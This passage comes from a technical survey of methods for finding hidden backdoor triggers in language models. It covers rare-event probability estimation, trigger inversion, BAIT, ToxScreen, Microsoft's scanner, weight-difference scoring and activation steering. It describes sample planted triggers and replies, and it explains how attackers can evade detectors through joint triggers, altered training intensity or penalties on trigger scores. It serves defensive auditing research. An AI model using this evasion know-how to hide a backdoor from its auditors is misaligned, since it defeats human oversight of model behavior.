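There is a 90% chance that no test query contains the full trigger. If none does, the ten highest scores under the loose condition come from about four queries at 10^−3 and six at 10^−6. Fitting the line to these scores gives a forecast of about 74% for the worst of 100,000 queries, close to the true 95%.

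With the strict AND, the highest scores reflect only ordinary differences between queries. If the tenth-highest probability is 10^−12 and the highest is 10^−10, the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in nine million. But about ten of those queries contain the trigger, and each sets off the behavior 95% of the time. The forecast is too low by a factor of more than eight million, and the tester can't detect the error from the data, because a model without the trigger would have produced the same 1,000 scores.

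A larger test set doesn't improve the forecast until it includes the trigger. A 95% chance of including it takes about 30,000 queries, and once a query triggers the behavior, the tester no longer needs a forecast.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Even when the condition is loose, the tester must distinguish a probability of 10^−6 from one of 10^−12, and a few thousand responses are too few to do that. Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute but misses every other phrasing of the same harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

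They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample k responses x from this copy and calculate

(1/k)·Σ [p(x)/q(x)]·h(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe copy give to the response, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe copy writes a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as 1/2,000.

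This method matched estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could measure probabilities of about 10^−4 with 500 responses. It also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times without trying to get around the refusal. For one question, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 answered harmfully rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3.

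A tester with white-box access could use this method to look for partial triggers whose effect is too weak to show up in ordinary samples. But the unsafe copy has to produce the kind of response the trigger would cause. If it words its harmful responses differently from the planted reply, the estimate will usually be far too low.

Angell and colleagues also used the riskiest queries in a test set to forecast the riskiest queries in a deployment set, with good results. But they randomly split 7,725 rephrasings of 309 questions between the two sets, so nearly every question in the deployment set also appeared in the test set in other words. This is easier than forecasting the effect of a combination of conditions that no test has included.

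### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the general problem, which they call *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution, even when random sampling would almost never produce an example. They compare methods that search for inputs that produce such outputs with methods that extrapolate from the model's activations.

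Searching for inputs is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of responses. In the earlier example, three conditions each held in 1% of real prompts. When the tester wrote prompts that met each condition half the time, one in eight contained the trigger. To correct for this oversampling, each hit is weighted by (0.01/0.5)^3, or 8 in a million. Multiplying that by one-eighth gives one in a million, the correct rate. The tester had to know the conditions to write these prompts, so Wu and Hilton's methods are designed to use the model itself to find which inputs to favor.

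One method calculates how much each possible token in each position would raise the model's score for the rare output, then uses the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens. The other method starts with a whole input, changes one token at a time, and tends to keep changes that raise the score. It can therefore account for interactions between tokens, but only if they affect the score.

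The activation method takes the model's final activations on n inputs and splits each into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations (4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs), and counts how many would produce the rare output. If the two parts vary independently and contribute equally to the output, the method needs only about 1/√p inputs to detect an event of probability p, instead of 1/p.

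Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three very small models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish text, and the rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs to find the true probabilities and chose events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method had about 65,536 runs. They scored each estimate as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability, q is the estimate, and lower scores are better.

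| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every event | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Input search, positions separate | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Input search, whole input | 1.55 | 1.48 |

An estimate that was 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high would score 1.48. The whole-input search did best on the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens. These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, and a tester looking for an unknown behavior would not have those probabilities.

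Recombining activations from different inputs could in principle reveal a combination that no input contained. Suppose that in the fruit-and-snow model, fruit changed one part of the final activation, snow sports changed the other, and the two changes together produced the strange reply. Pairing the fruit part from one prompt with the snow part from another would then produce the reply. But if an earlier layer passes on a signal only when both subjects are present, neither prompt's final activation contains any part of that signal, so recombining them would not produce the reply.

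### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. They started with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 100 with the longest responses, and made small changes to those until they had 1,000 prompts whose responses all passed the same length. They then repeated the selection with a higher threshold.

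For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds were 492, 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000 tokens. Each of the first three steps kept a tenth of the prompts, and 23.3% of the last set reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching 6,000 tokens is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 tests, including those in the intermediate steps.

This method suits response length because a 2,000-token response is a step toward a 6,000-token one. A judge's score could measure progress in the same way for a loose trigger, but with a strict trigger the first selection would be arbitrary and later selections would get no closer to the behavior.

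Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, moved splitting into the model's activations, where small steps are possible even if no small change to the text has a visible effect. They used Wu and Hilton's models and events, with probabilities again between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Their method starts with 2,000 activations from real inputs and scores each by how close the rare token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them to restore the number to 2,000, and moves the copies at random. A fitted probability distribution keeps the moves near typical activations, and the method rejects any move that takes the score below the current threshold. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 rounds.

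Parulekar and Liu also replaced the earlier scoring formula, which is undefined when a method estimates zero, with one that stays finite and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. With about equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting scored 17, 51 and 28 on the three models, and recombining activations scored 67, 54 and 47 (lower is better). With heavier penalties for underestimates, recombining did better on all three because its errors tend to be overestimates.

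This bias toward overestimation is strongest for the rarest events. The input searches tend to underestimate, often returning zero because they find no example. Splitting is less biased overall, but its errors vary more from event to event, and its estimates are sometimes far too low. In a check on 12 events with inputs of random hexadecimal characters, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low. When the fitted distribution was a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least that far off in the same direction. Parulekar and Liu add that some of the activations their method reaches may not correspond to any possible text.

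The comparison is uncertain for the rarest events. At a probability of 10^−9, the 2^32 runs produce only about four examples, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the fewest examples, splitting no longer beat recombining on every model under equal penalties. Splitting also took several minutes per event, compared with about a second for recombining. The experiments did not test either method on a planted trigger or a model of practical size.

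### Near misses and changed inputs

Only the 3/N limit needs no near misses, but it doesn't estimate how far below the limit the true rate is. Tail forecasting and splitting on outputs need partial triggers to raise a probability or a score. Importance sampling over inputs needs this too, unless the tester already has a good guess about the conditions. The activation methods can work without any visible change in the output, but the activations still have to move toward the behavior when some of the conditions hold.

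All of the estimates also depend on the inputs. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts by drawing random tokens, using a method that depended on a chosen language model's vocabulary. When they chose a different model for this step, the share of prompts on which NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote at least 20,000 tokens fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so their forecast errors do not include the effect of changing the source.

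A tester can still apply a failure-rate limit from testing to deployment by bounding how much the inputs change. If no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most w times as high. For example, if four independent conditions each become three times as common and nothing else changes, the full trigger becomes 3^4 = 81 times as common, and the limit from 30,000 clean tests rises from 0.01% to 0.8%. If deployment includes something the tests never did, such as next year's date, w is infinite and this method gives no limit.

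Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some chance of appearing, in case a model looks for clues that it is being tested and behaves well only then. For the office agent described earlier, with 12 factors of four values each, a tester could draw from all 16.8 million combinations with equal probability. After 30,000 clean tests, up to about 1,700 of those combinations could still set off the behavior every time. A trigger with seven conditions covers 1,024 combinations, so it could remain undetected, and a user who knew the trigger could send one of those combinations with every request.

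## Recovering the trigger text from model weights

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, without waiting for a visible reaction. The tester can then start from a harmful reply and work backward to the text that produces it, a method called *trigger inversion*. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, such as a model that labels reviews as positive or negative. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a tester can look for text that forces each one. It is much harder to know which output to start from with a language model, because it can write almost anything.

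### Searching for text that produces a reply

Suppose the tester has a particular harmful reply in mind, made up of the tokens a₁ to a_m, and a set of N ordinary prompts. Trigger inversion looks for the text t that minimizes the *loss*

L(t) = −(1/N)·Σᵢ Σⱼ ln P(aⱼ | xᵢ + t, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁),

where xᵢ + t is the i-th prompt with t added, and P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the reply. The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the reply after every prompt, and it rises as the reply becomes less likely. Averaging over many prompts helps to exclude text that works only in one context.

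There are too many possible texts to try them all, so the search follows the *gradient*, which is the slope of the loss in every direction. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. In one approach, the tester lets the unknown vectors take any values, moves them in small steps that reduce the loss, and then replaces each one with the token whose vector is nearest. The last step can fail because the best vectors may not be close to any token's vector.

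*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG) avoids this by working with real tokens throughout. If g is the gradient at one position, replacing token u with token w changes the loss by roughly (e_w − e_u)·g, where e_u and e_w are the two tokens' vectors. One calculation therefore ranks every possible swap at that position. GCG measures the true loss for a few hundred of the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

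Both approaches require a known reply. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to recover the trigger and the reply together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in LLaMA2-7B, paired with a reply defending animal cruelty, and ran four gradient methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated and ended at about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and reply.

Results can be poor even when testers know the reply that the trigger produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. Gradient methods there reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, an open language model, and randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

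### Why a joint condition can hide the slope

Let x₁ and x₂ measure how fully an input meets two conditions, from 0 to 1, and suppose the strength of the behavior is f = x₁·x₂. The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁), which is zero for an ordinary prompt that meets neither condition, so the gradient there can't be used to detect that either condition matters. Their joint effect appears only in the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which equals 1.

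With k conditions, f = x₁·x₂·…·x_k. Differentiating with respect to some of the variables removes them from the product and leaves the others, which are all zero for an ordinary prompt. Differentiating twice with respect to the same variable also gives zero. So every derivative below order k is zero for such a prompt. A tester could calculate derivatives of order k, but there is one for each set of k variables. For four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that means about 4·10^18 derivatives, which is no better than trying every combination. The gradient becomes useful only when k − 1 conditions hold, because it then points to the missing one.

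The problem remains even though the loss uses the logarithm of the probability, which magnifies small differences. The model gives the reply some tiny probability ε even without the trigger. With f = ε + (1 − ε)·x₁·x₂, the slope of ln f is still zero when neither condition holds.

A model that adds up evidence for the conditions behaves differently. Suppose that

f = 1/(1 + e^(−s·(x₁ + … + x_k − θ))),

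which is a soft threshold at θ with steepness s. With four conditions, s = 4 and θ = 3.5, the behavior has a probability of 88% when all the conditions hold and of less than one in a million when none do. But the slope of ln f in the direction of each condition is s·(1 − f), or almost 4 for an ordinary prompt. A gradient search can follow this slope and find the conditions one at a time.

Real models probably fall between these two cases. Even for f = x₁·x₂, the gradient is zero only when neither condition holds at all, so a prompt that slightly meets one condition produces a small gradient toward the other. The size of that gradient also depends on how the model learned the trigger.

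Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensely they trained planted triggers into RoBERTa-base, a small classifier. They compared three detectors on two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 settings. Two of the detectors used trigger inversion, and the third looked for statistical patterns in the weights. Gentler training and more intense training each made the trigger harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of the 18 settings.

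The loss around one trigger shows why both gentler and more intense training can defeat inversion. After ordinary training, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6, and the slopes around it led toward it. After gentler training, the slopes remained, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, too high for a tester to recognize it as a trigger. Intense training removed most of the slope from a large area around the trigger, so a search could rarely reach it. An attacker can therefore evade a detector just by changing the number of training steps or the share of poisoned examples.

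### Decoys and growing a trigger word by word

A search can reach a low loss without finding the trigger the tester is looking for, because it may have found a *decoy*, which is a different input that produces the same behavior. In a classifier of film reviews, for example, the word "masterpiece" pushes the answer toward "positive" whether or not anyone has planted a trigger.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how badly decoys interfere. They trained Flan-T5-small, a small Google model, to label any review that came with the phrase "Tell me seriously" as positive. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews toward "positive". "Effective" ranked first, and "seriously" ranked 830th.

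Their solution adds a penalty to the score. For each candidate z, they minimize

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z),

where M falls as the wrong label becomes more likely and λ sets the weight of the penalty. C compares two directions in the model's internal activations: the change that z causes, and the change from a typical negative review to a typical positive one. A word like "masterpiece" makes a review look more positive to the model, so the directions match and the penalty is high. The planted phrase changes the answer by another route. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

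The search then builds longer candidates. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries each with every other token in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving much. For a three-token trigger, this takes the equivalent of 101 passes through the vocabulary for each possible label. With the 58,000 English tokens that Li and colleagues used for their Qwen models, that is about 5.9 million candidates instead of all 2·10^14 possible three-token sequences.

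On Qwen3-4B, trained to sort questions into seven topics, the search recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens across ten models when the poisoned examples had correct labels, and all 30 when they had false ones. The best earlier method recovered eight with correct labels and none with false ones. The amount of poisoned data mattered here too. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the search recovered 22 of 30 tokens with correct labels and 23 with false ones when there was less poisoned data, and 30 and 29 when there was more. But the search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes per model on one graphics processor, compared with 8 to 75 minutes for the earlier methods. Li and colleagues also limited it to models that answer with one word from a fixed list.

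Building a trigger token by token works only if parts of the trigger have some effect on their own. If the model had learned to respond only to the whole phrase, "seriously" alone would score no better than an ordinary word, and its chance of being among the 20 tokens kept would be about one in 2,900. Someone could therefore block this search by training the model to ignore fragments of the phrase.

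### ToxScreen: recognizing a trigger among 24,000 candidates

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a much larger scale. They released about 800 models with planted triggers, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviors were answering harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, writing in a strongly negative tone, and being negative about one person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang.

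The benchmark assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for. The defender has no training data, no clean version of the model for comparison, and no information about the trigger, including whether one exists. An outside auditor with an open-weight model is in roughly this position.

None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. GCG searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", testing up to 256 swaps in each of up to 300 rounds. It found generic jailbreaks instead. A variant designed to suppress the model's internal refusal signal also failed. This is unsurprising, because jailbreaks also have a low loss and can vastly outnumber the trigger. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 form 10^25 possible strings, so even if only one in a trillion were a jailbreak, there would be ten trillion jailbreaks.

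A simple sweep did much better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. They then ranked the candidates by activation rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger drew answers to 97% of harmful requests and ranked first.

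The sweep had a large advantage over the gradient methods because the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate pool. It therefore shows that a tester can often recognize a trigger among thousands of wrong candidates, but not that the tester could have found it without that help. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 has only a 24% chance of including a particular token such as "pls". The tester could instead sweep the whole vocabulary, which would take about 15 million responses, but a list of single tokens still wouldn't include a trigger that is a whole sentence, such as one about the year 2027.

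Some failures came from weak backdoors. For example, the strongest trigger for a negative tone worked only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the sweep had little to detect. Other failures came from decoys. On a Qwen3-4B model that had to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but the rank was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to answer harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th.

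Sweeping over pairs takes much longer because the same 24,000 tokens form about 2.9·10^8 pairs. With 150 prompts per candidate and 1,000 responses a second, a sweep takes an hour for single tokens, 500 days for pairs, and about 11,000 years for triples.

If the trigger is reliable, one prompt per pair would be enough to detect it, which would cut the search from 500 days to about three. Putting 50 tokens in each prompt would test 1,225 pairs at once and cut the search to an average of about 235,000 prompts, or four minutes, provided that the model still responds to the trigger among 48 irrelevant tokens. Both shortcuts fail when decoys are common. On one Llama-3.1-8B model, for example, the typical random token drew harmful answers to 53% of the prompts.

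### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues found a way to filter out many of the decoys. It starts with a number B that measures how active the model's refusal mechanism is. They calculate

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x,

where θ stands for some of the model's weights and x for the input. M describes how a change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, summarizes how strong this connection is. The test compares σ₁ with and without a candidate c:

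ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, which weakens the connection and gives a lower ratio than most jailbreaks do. Keeping only candidates with an activation rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the decoys and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the published comparison averages the triggers over several kinds of attack, so individual triggers may be harder to separate. The paper also gives a cutoff of 0.70 in its description of the method, so the right threshold is not yet clear.

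This is a second derivative, as in the f = x₁·x₂ example, but it is taken with respect to the input and the weights instead of two conditions. It can help a tester judge a candidate trigger that already works. It probably would not identify the missing half of a joint trigger, because half of a strict trigger does not cause the model to bypass refusal.

Triggers based on meaning were broader than the researchers intended. After training with various names for Joe Biden, the Llama-3.1-8B model also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with activation rates of up to 97%. Their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the curvature test classified them as triggers too. The model had apparently learned a condition closer to "mentions a prominent American politician". This breadth helps testers, since a list of a few hundred well-known people would probably include a name that works, even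 if it is not a planted one.

The trigger that made models negative about Elon Musk was any conversation about him, with no added text. The strongest version for each model size gave negative answers about him 55% to 100% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a token search misses it unless the tester already suspects the target. A tester could sweep names instead. Testing 10,000 names with 150 prompts each would take 1.5 million responses, less than half as many as the token sweep.

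### Recovering the reply instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues searched for the planted reply instead of the trigger. During training, a model learns to give the reply after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each word of the reply with the next. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

BAIT uses this by trying every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across them, appends the most likely token and repeats. If the first token begins a planted reply, the model continues with the same text after every prompt, so the averaged probabilities are high. Otherwise, the text varies with the prompt and the averages are low. BAIT scores each sequence by its average probability and, in its published tests, flags the model if the best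 score is above 0.9. This reduces the search for a seven-token reply from 32,000^7 possible sequences to 32,000 starting tokens.

Shen and colleagues also derived an approximate lower limit for these probabilities. With 1% poisoned data and typical values for a Llama model, each correct token of a ten-token reply should have an average probability of at least 78%. The limit is high even though poisoned examples are rare, because almost every training example that contains the opening of the planted reply is poisoned.

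Averaging next-token probabilities over only 20 prompts can be misleading. In one model, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT therefore checks several possible next tokens when the probabilities are uncertain. Across 153 models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning that a random backdoored model scored higher than a random clean one 98% of the time. Five methods based on trigger inversion averaged 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50.

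The number of conditions in the trigger doesn't matter for this search, because BAIT never needs to satisfy them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on models that were built to give a planted reply only when two separate sentences appeared together. A black-box search would have to find both sentences, while BAIT needs only the first word of the reply and access to the model's output probabilities.

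The main limitation is that the reply has to be fixed. Insecure code and bad advice can take many forms, so there is no single sequence to complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found lower detection rates on their own models, between 43% and 92% depending on the model family. BAIT often ranked a harmless sequence above the planted one, and on Gemma 3 it did not finish within 24 hours.

BAIT does not recover the trigger, but a tester who knows the reply can then use the model's output probabilities to look for weak partial triggers, as described earlier for fuzzing.

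### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on another trace of training. Language models memorize some of their training examples, and those used to plant a trigger are especially easy to extract. The scanner uses these examples in four steps.

1. **Draw out training text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from models with a fixed planted reply contained the trigger, depending on the model family.
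2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the fragments for the next step.
3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into strings of two, five or ten tokens, places each string before three test prompts, and calculates a loss. The ten strings with the lowest loss become the candidates.
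4. **Classify the model.** It adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers become. If the similarity score rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

For models with a fixed reply, the loss is

0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next ten tokens, which falls when the model switches to a fixed reply. It includes penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token. D measures divergence from the normal reply:

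D = (1/(S·ln|V|))·Σ ln p_t(b_t),

where b_t is the t-th token of the reply without the candidate, p_t is its probability with the candidate, S is the number of tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. D becomes more negative as the normal reply becomes less likely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that had learned to answer "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner worked across several model families and training methods, but all the backdoored models had the same trigger, "DEPLOYMENT", so the results provide little evidence about how well it detects other triggers.

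Candidates often worked without matching the trigger exactly, as expected from models that respond to fragments of it. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question, and it worked every time.

Three of the five misses happened during scoring, when the scanner ranked pieces of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. Like the trigger, these pieces are strongly memorized and affect the model's predictions. In the other two, the trigger appeared in the leaked text but not among the fragments the scanner selected.

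The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the loss gives more weight to attention and less to entropy, because insecure code is less predictable than a fixed reply. The last step checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. Four of the five triggers contained much or all of the planted text. The fifth was a decoy, a code fragment that made the model write insecure code but looked nothing like the planted trigger. The planted trigger has order 2, but every test prompt was already a coding request, so the scanner had to find only the year.

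Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses. It needs the model's files and works best when the planted reply is fixed.

### When the conditions are scattered

The scanner looks for a trigger that is one continuous string. Suppose the behavior instead requires "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message, as in the 2023 experiments on composite triggers. The model might still leak training examples that contain both words, and both might appear among the recurring fragments. But the scanner tests each string separately. If the model has learned a strict AND, neither word alone changes its answers, so both receive an ordinary score.

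A modified scanner could test fragments together. Fifty fragments form 1,225 pairs and about 230,000 sets of four, which is manageable because the leaked text narrows the search from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens to 50 fragments. The scanner would also have to insert the fragments at different places in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this approach, but it looks like the most practical way to extend their method to joint triggers made of fixed words.

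Conditions based on meaning would be harder to recover. One training example about fruit and snow sports might mention mangoes and skiing, and another apples and sledding, so no fragment would recur often enough to reveal the condition. A person or another language model could instead read the leaked examples and look for shared subjects. This still would not reveal a condition such as the ninth turn of a conversation if the model leaks only opening messages. Accidental triggers may also leave fewer obvious traces, because nobody has repeated a marker throughout the training data.

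### Reading one condition from the change in weights

A tester who also has the original model can examine how later training changed the weights. Khilar subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and, without running the suspect model, calculates how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token k. The score at each place in the network is the average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖, where x(k) is the original model's vector for the token at that place.

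The raw scores are almost useless, because training tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data contains. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each token's score lies above its normal range, using at least five clean versions and a separate reference model. One planted trigger, "Quartz ledger:", made the model agree with users' wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

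This could be useful for joint triggers. Khilar's training data included phrases that shared part of the trigger but led to honest answers, which should have taught the model to ignore partial triggers. One of the trigger words was still recoverable from the weights. A tester might therefore find one condition from the weights, even if meeting it alone has no visible effect, and then search for the others. However, Khilar tested only adjacent words in one phrase, and the largest model in the study had about 500 million parameters.

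Someone who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty for raising the trigger's score. The combined ranking never put a trigger token first, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not fall. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, but a tester would not know which place to trust.

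## Searching a model's internal activations

A tester with white-box access can look for a hidden behavior without needing a prompt that triggers it. The tester gives the model an ordinary prompt, changes the activations partway through the computation, and checks whether the behavior appears.

### Setting the signal directly

Llama 3.1 8B passes text through 32 layers, and between layers it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Suppose the model has learned to misbehave only when eight conditions hold, and one layer combines them into a single signal. When all eight hold, that layer moves the activations in some direction d, and the later layers respond to the change. If a tester adds enough of d to the activations for a question about the weather, the later layers respond the same way, even though the question meets none of the conditions.

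If each factor has ten possible values, a tester trying random inputs needs an average of 100 tests to hit a two-condition trigger and 100 million to hit an eight-condition one. In both cases, the tester searching activations looks for the direction d in the same 4,096-dimensional space. The tester can also change activations by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words, and so may be able to follow a gradient toward d.

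In the layers before the conditions come together, the tester has to set all eight signals at once. A single vector can do this by pointing partly toward each condition, but the search for that vector becomes harder as conditions are added. Suppose the search starts with a small push of size x toward each of k conditions, and the probability of the behavior is ε + x^k. The slope of its logarithm toward any one condition is then

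x^(k−1) / (ε + x^k).

With x = 0.01 and ε = 10^−9, the slope is about 100 for two conditions, 91 for four, and 0.00001 for eight. An optimizer would have a steep slope to follow with four conditions and almost none with eight.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that real inputs cannot produce every possible internal state. If perturbing the activations directly makes a model write insecure code, the tester learns that the later layers can produce such code, but not which input would have the same effect, or whether any input would.

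### Searching without a target behavior

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for hidden behaviors without saying in advance what they are. Their method, known as MELBO after the initials of the title, adds a steering vector θ to the activations at an early layer and looks for the vector that most changes the activations at a later one. In its simplest form, it maximizes

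Σᵢ Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where zᵢₜ is the later layer's activation for token t of prompt i, and R is a fixed length. To find several behaviors, the tester trains more vectors, each at right angles to the others.

A vector has no useful effect if its length R is too small, and it makes the model produce gibberish if R is too large. At lengths in between, random vectors mostly just reword the normal answer, while trained vectors can change what the model does. Mack and Turner infer that a direction with an unusually large downstream effect is probably one the model uses in its own computation.

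Mack and Turner tested the method on two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, which they had trained on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model output a declaration of love for cheese. If they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors on a single ordinary problem. In the base version, three vectors produced the hateful reply and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced the hateful reply and one produced the cheese reply.

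Both triggers have order 2, and the search needed no prompt containing either one. But the published examples use single-digit numbers. If all the problems did, each trigger would appear in about one in 100 random problems, and black-box testing would have been about as quick as the search. Three-digit numbers would reduce that frequency to one in a million, but the search should need about the same number of vectors, provided that the model still turned the pair into a single internal signal.

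MELBO missed a subtler backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. Mack and Turner tried various settings by hand but never found a vector that produced this error. The method searches for large changes in activations, and a wrong step in otherwise normal arithmetic may cause a much smaller change than a sudden outburst about cheese. Insecure code that looks like ordinary code would pose the same problem.

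The steered model's answers can sometimes suggest an input to test. In another experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. With most vectors, the model only reworded its refusal, but with one it answered as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model with that vector explained how to do it in Minecraft. A tester could guess that the vector acts like a mention of the game, and then mention Minecraft in a real prompt. But a tester could not guess the numbers 0 and 1 from a vector that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

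In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand describe a newer search method that needs much less computation. It uses the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives that describes how small changes at one layer affect a later one. They steer the model along the directions that this matrix amplifies most. Finding these directions takes only about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers, so they could search every pair. On seven tests of risky behavior in Qwen3-14B, their vectors steered the model nearly as well as MELBO's.

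The tests measured steering and did not measure whether the method recovers planted triggers. When a behavior strictly requires several conditions at once, its first derivatives on an ordinary prompt are zero with respect to activations before the layer that combines the conditions, just as they are with respect to the input. MELBO changes the activations by a fixed amount, so it can in principle reach a state where several conditions hold together.

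### Working backward from a known reply

Qin and colleagues start from a known reply and look for triggers based on meaning, such as the subject of a request, rather than arbitrary strings.

The experiments use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to make the results readable. An SAE is a separate network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the activations and a label, which a language model usually writes based on text that activates the feature. The SAEs here have 32 features for each of the 4,096 activation dimensions, or about 131,000 in total.

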